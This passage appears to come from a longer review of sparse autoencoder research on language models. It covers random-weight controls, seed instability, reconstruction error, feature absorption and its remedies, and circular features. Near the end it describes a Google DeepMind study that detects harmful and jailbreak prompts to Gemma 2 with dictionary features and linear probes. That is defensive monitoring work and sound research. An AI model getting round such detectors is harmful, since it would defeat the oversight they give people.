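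The researchers replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. One version kept the trained token vectors, and another randomised those too. They also tested the models before any training. As a control, they ran the trained model but replaced each token's vector with new random noise every time the token appeared.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 features from each dictionary. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and predicted from each description whether the feature fired on those tokens. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smaller models.

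A simple calculation shows how a random network can produce such features. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where z lists a few active features and D holds their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

A random linear layer changes the directions of features but not which ones are active. If the input already represents words as sparse combinations of features, a random layer can pass those features on in a form that an autoencoder can recover. Real layers also have non-linear functions, but in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments a small random network preserved this sparse structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it.

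The features of trained and random models did differ in how many distinct tokens activated them. Features in the random models tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues object to using a high average score for descriptions as proof that a dictionary has captured what a model has learned. Because of the difference in tokens, they don't conclude that dictionaries miss it.

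They also discuss earlier work on chess, in which dictionaries for trained models found far more meaningful structure than those for random ones. They doubt that this result carries over to language, because a word such as "serendipitous" is both meaningful and rare, so features that merely track rare inputs will look meaningful. In chess, useful concepts such as a knight attacking two pieces at once need not be rare.

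Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that the share of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of similarity thresholds, while many feature descriptions still scored well. Measuring reproducibility can therefore reveal a difference between trained and random models that description scores miss. The drop is a little puzzling, because one would expect features for single tokens to be easy to find again.

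### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used partly random autoencoders as a control on a trained model. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each dictionary had 73,728 features. The "frozen decoder" version kept its decoder directions at their random starting values, and the "frozen encoder" version did the same with its encoder directions. In the "soft-frozen" version, feature directions could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values.

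The soft-frozen version performed most like the normally trained dictionary. In one comparison, it reproduced 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for the normal dictionary. In another, its descriptions were 88% accurate, compared with 90%. The fully frozen versions reproduced much less of the variation, at 58% and 60%.

The near-ties are less alarming than they seem, because a soft-frozen dictionary is far from random. A similarity of 0.8 fixes 0.8² = 64% of a direction's squared length, and training can point the other 36% wherever it helps. Training can also adjust the encoder freely.

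The frozen decoder's result on finding concepts is harder to dismiss. The test searches a dictionary for the single feature that best detects a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures its accuracy. At one sparsity level, the frozen decoder and the normal dictionary both scored 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Finding a good match for a concept is therefore weak evidence unless a random dictionary does worse on the same search.

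Editing tests separated normal dictionaries from those with frozen decoders more clearly. The aim was to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. Normal dictionaries scored 0.72–0.74 at the higher numbers of active features, and those with frozen decoders scored 0.57–0.62. The soft-frozen version did at least as well as normal training. The paper presents all these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, and explicitly not as a verdict against the method.

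Its other experiment helps to interpret the disagreement between seeds. It used artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and average number of active ones. When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK dictionary reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while an ordinary top-k dictionary recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, top-k recovered 43% and three other designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common features.

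In this experiment there was a definite list of features, and most of the dictionaries did not contain all of it. Dictionaries of a real model can therefore disagree even if the model has a definite list. They can also agree and still be wrong, because a biased training method can produce the same error from every seed.

### Working with one dictionary

Researchers can make a dictionary more reproducible by combining features from several dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary dictionary and reproduced GPT-2's activations about as well. The descriptions of its features were slightly better, averaging 0.85 against 0.82, but it did slightly worse on two tests of removing selected features.

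Pooling multiplies the compute needed for training, which would be a serious obstacle for a dictionary with tens of millions of entries. It also leaves out the unstable features without explaining them. During the final training, some of the chosen features shifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that such directions are useful for reconstruction.

Many uses of a dictionary don't require it to be the only possible one. The findings about Claude 3 Sonnet's code error feature, for example, would still hold if another training run divided code errors differently. A dictionary can also suggest a hypothesis that researchers then test without it, as Kissane and colleagues did with the role of "and" in GPT-2 Small. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard a dictionary as "a pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations.

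Instability is a bigger problem for claims about the whole list. The number of features in one dictionary isn't an estimate of how many the model has, and a boundary between two features may result only from the random seed. Failing to find a feature is also weaker evidence of its absence than it looks. If a feature for some dangerous concept appears in half of all training runs, a search of one dictionary will miss it half the time, and a search of four independently trained ones will miss it about 6% of the time. If it appears in only 5% of runs, a search of twenty dictionaries will still miss it 36% of the time.

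## What the dictionaries miss: reconstruction error and unrecognised cases

Even if training produced the same dictionary from every random seed, that dictionary would leave part of the model undescribed. Some of what is missing is in the reconstruction error, which no entry covers. More is missing from the entries themselves, because a feature can fail to activate on cases that its label covers.

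### What the error contains

The most hopeful explanation of the error is that it consists of features a larger dictionary would learn. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested this on the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries, using about 247,000 activations to measure how well a linear function of the activation could predict the error.

If the error is a sum of missing features at nearly right angles, a linear function of the activation should easily predict the error's squared length. Suppose a dictionary lacks two features, which have strengths of 1 and 2 whenever they are active. When both are active, the error's squared length is 1² + 2² = 5. A linear function can get the same answer by multiplying the activation's components along the two missing directions by 1 and 2 and adding the results, which gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. It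 is also right when only one of the features is active.

Linear functions predicted 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length, but 15–72% of the variation in the error vector itself. Shrinkage could explain some of this, since Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% too short, but not all of it. If shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation, and the similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

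The rest of the error is nonlinear, meaning that no linear function of the activation predicts it. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, this nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew with the number of active features held fixed, so larger dictionaries reduced only the linear part. Suppose a dictionary leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, and half of that is nonlinear. If the trend continues, any larger dictionary with the same sparsity will still leave at least 15% unexplained. In other layers the nonlinear error shrank somewhat, though there were few dictionaries to compare.

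Engels and colleagues also trained a new autoencoder on each part of one dictionary's error. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These modest differences fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features, but they don't show what it contains instead. Both parts of the error raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part does affect the model's performance.

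The researchers kept the dictionary's directions and replaced the encoder with a slower, better method of choosing which features should be active. This reduced the total error slightly but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

### Why random noise does less damage

In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that replacing a model's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction of them raised the model's loss more than a random change of the same size did. He called the errors "pathological", as Engels and colleagues recount.

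One likely reason is that most random directions barely overlap with the directions the model uses. If later layers respond to only 100 of the residual stream's 2,304 dimensions, a random error has, on average, only about 4% (100/2,304) of its squared length in those dimensions. An error made of missing features could have nearly all of its squared length in them.

Follow-up studies by Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Daniel Lee instead compared the dictionary's errors with changes to the model's activation in the direction of the difference between two randomly chosen activations. The errors were no worse than these changes. Gurnee's result does mean that the errors can't be dismissed as noise, but it doesn't show that they are unusually harmful, because random noise does unusually little harm.

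### A feature that skips a word

Feature absorption is harder to notice because it can occur without increasing the reconstruction error. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it using the task of naming a word's first letter, which has easily checked answers. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples and measures how far an activation points along it. They then looked for the dictionary feature most similar to each probe.

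In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 appears to respond to words starting with S. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a probe for words starting with S classifies it correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fires instead. Its direction has a similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

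Removing feature 1085 weakened the model's preference for the right letter far more than removing any other feature. After the researchers took the probe's direction out of feature 1085, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. The feature therefore passes later layers the information that "short" starts with S, although its label doesn't mention this.

A calculation with two directions shows why training favours this arrangement. Let s stand for "starts with S" and t for the word "short", with both directions of length 1 and at right angles. Ignoring everything else about the words, the activation is s for "snake" and s + t for "short". A dictionary with separate features uses the directions s and t:

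f_S = s · x  f_short = t · x

An absorbing dictionary keeps s but replaces t with (s + t)/√2, and computes

f_S = ReLU(s · x − t · x)  f_short = √2 (t · x)

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly, with these activations:

| Word | Separate features | Absorbing features |
|---|---|---|
| "snake" | S = 1, short = 0 | S = 1, short = 0 |
| "short" | S = 1, short = 1 | S = 0, short = 1.41 |

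On "short", the absorbing dictionary uses one active feature instead of two, and total activity falls from 2 to 1.41. This lowers the sparsity penalty, just as a combined "blue square" feature does. The merged feature introduces no reconstruction error because "short" always starts with S. If t could appear without s, the merged feature would add an s that wasn't there.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four features. When the features fired independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could fire only alongside another, more general one, the autoencoder's latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever both were present. The other two features were unaffected.

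The researchers found absorption in every language model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their absorption rate is the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. A case counts as absorbed if none of the general features fires and a different feature, which points partly along the probe's direction, affects the answer much more than any other. The rate is probably an underestimate because it excludes cases where the general feature fires weakly or several features share the absorbed direction.

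Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. This makes a catalogue harder to complete, because enlarging a dictionary to include rarer concepts also leaves more gaps in its general features. The rates for first letters may not apply to other subjects, though, because few concepts are as strictly defined as a word's first letter.

### Nested dictionaries and later remedies

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to make absorption costly. Their autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each consisting of the first m features of the full one. Every nested dictionary has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and training adds up their errors:

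L = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖² + other terms

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features. In the example with "short", suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the S feature. If that feature fires on "short", the smallest dictionary misses only t, and the squared error is 1. If it doesn't fire, the dictionary misses both s and t, and the error is 2. Absorption now adds 1 to the reconstruction error and removes only 0.59λ from the sparsity penalty, so it lowers the total loss only when λ is above about 1.7.

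On artificial data, the Matryoshka autoencoder's general features stayed active in cases where an ordinary autoencoder's did not. On Gemma 2 2B, it had much less absorption than other designs but slightly worse reconstruction. Google adopted this kind of training for Gemma Scope 2.

Some absorption remains. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to reduce it further by replacing 30% of the words in the training text with "…" before running the language model. This breaks up some of the regular combinations that absorption exploits. They tested dictionaries of 4,096 features, all with Matryoshka training, and higher scores mean less absorption:

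| Model and method | 20 active features | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, ordinary text | 86.1 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| Pythia-160M, masked text | 88.5 | 93.5 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary text | 90.8 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, masked text | 94.6 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 99.0 |

Assuming the score is 100 minus the absorption rate, masking reduced the rate from about 14% to 12% in the sparsest Pythia dictionary. Masking helped most when few features were active, and it made Gemma's results slightly worse with 80 and 160 active features. These dictionaries are much smaller than those in public suites, and absorption tends to increase with dictionary size.

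Other remedies from 2026 also change the training objective. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to judging sparsity one example at a time, and adds a term that encourages the autoencoder to choose features consistently across examples. It reports much less absorption without worse reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (2026) tries to learn the hierarchy of general and specific features directly.

A sparsity penalty can also make specific features disappear into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as apple, banana and pear, in which each member shares a "fruit" direction and has its own direction of strength α. If k members are active at once, separate features cost kλ when the penalty is λ per active feature. A single fruit feature costs λ but leaves an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

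λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For three active fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Direct comparisons of loss on artificial data closely matched the predicted thresholds, and autoencoders trained on such data roughly matched them in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a different kind of absorption from the gaps that Chanin and colleagues measured, so a remedy for one won't necessarily fix the other.

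### Weak activations and busy features

A feature can also fire where its label doesn't apply, usually weakly, as the Arabic feature in the one-layer model did. Ignoring activations below a threshold would remove many of these false positives, but also some correct activations and part of the reconstruction. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025) lists weak activations that don't seem interpretable among the flaws of current dictionaries.

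Smith and colleagues point out a related problem with features that fire on a large share of tokens. These features tend to be harder to interpret, but an average score over all entries hides this. For example, a dictionary for a vector of 2,000 numbers might have 100,000 entries, of which 98,000 each respond to one particular pair of words, while the other 2,000 have no clear meaning but do nearly all the reconstruction. Then 98% of the entries could pass a test of their labels, yet most of what is active on an ordinary sentence would be unexplained. They therefore recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it fires.

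The team also tested a penalty on these frequently active features, like the one in Gemma Scope 2. One reader objected that some of the features might be parts of a real multidimensional structure, in which case splitting them up would improve the labels but worsen the description of the model. The team agreed this was plausible.

### Features that form a circle

Some concepts don't seem to have a single direction. Engels and other colleagues found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models, including one for the days of the week. In an idealised version, day n is at the point

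(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

The days of the week lie on a circle, each about 51° from the next, so moving three days forward is a turn of about 154° from any starting day. Neither coordinate means much alone. A feature for the horizontal coordinate would fire to different degrees on several days and might look polysemantic.

A dictionary could instead have a separate feature for each day. This would cover all seven concepts but not the order of the days, which depends on how the seven directions are arranged. Neighbouring days are only about 51° apart, so an activation for Tuesday has a component of about 0.62 along Monday's direction, and the Monday feature needs a high threshold to stay inactive.

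It is unclear how much of a language model has this kind of structure. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function could predict the squared length of whole activations almost perfectly, as expected if activations were sums of many ordinary one-dimensional features. They also cite a study of small recurrent networks, an older type of model, which found "onion-like" features that don't fit in any linear subspace, so a longer list of directions would not fully describe them.

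### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues tested whether these flaws matter in practice by trying to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They compared dictionary features with a linear probe on the residual stream at layer 20. Some prompts included jailbreaks, instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. Others contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as counting its words.

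The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on another 3,850 from different sources, with new jailbreaks. They expected a few well-chosen features to do better than a probe on these unfamiliar prompts, because a probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

The probe instead did better than the dictionary features. The score was the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single feature couldn't separate even the training prompts well. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the dictionaries further on chats closed only about half of the gap.

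The researchers also trained a probe on the dictionary's whole reconstruction, so that it could use every feature at once. On unfamiliar prompts, it scored 0.048 lower than the probe on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the dictionary was trained on chats. On familiar prompts, the two probes' scores differed by only about 0.002. The reconstruction error therefore contains some information that helps to recognise harmful intent.

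The dictionary did help in preparing the data. Only the harmless group of training prompts contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among those that best separated the two groups. The team removed such differences before the comparison, which probably helped the probe too. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), found that simpler methods could also detect such flaws in datasets. Across many datasets, they also found that adding dictionary-based classifiers to a set of standard ones didn't consistently improve the results.

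Defenders of sparse autoencoders mostly disputed what the test shows. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect dictionary might not beat a probe here. He thought the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts, not whether the dictionary found the right ones. He would prefer a test in which people read the labels and decide which features a classifier may use. This objection doesn't explain why probing the reconstruction worked less well, since that probe could use everything the dictionary had preserved.

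Another reader suggested that the model's concept of "harmful intent" might differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the prompts. A probe trained on those labels learns the labellers' concept, while a good dictionary should find the model's. Predicting whether the model will refuse a request would then be a fairer test.

The company Goodfire argues in *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* that tests with clean labels and little change between training and use may underestimate dictionaries. But Google's test deliberately included such a change. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims that dictionaries can beat simple baselines at a different task, changing a model's behaviour.

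Google's team decided to give lower priority to research on improving sparse autoencoders. One member told Marks that the decision also reflected failures on other tasks, as well as problems such as absorption and missing features. Marks accepted that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model had reason to be disappointed. He had not counted on one, and thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should already be useful.
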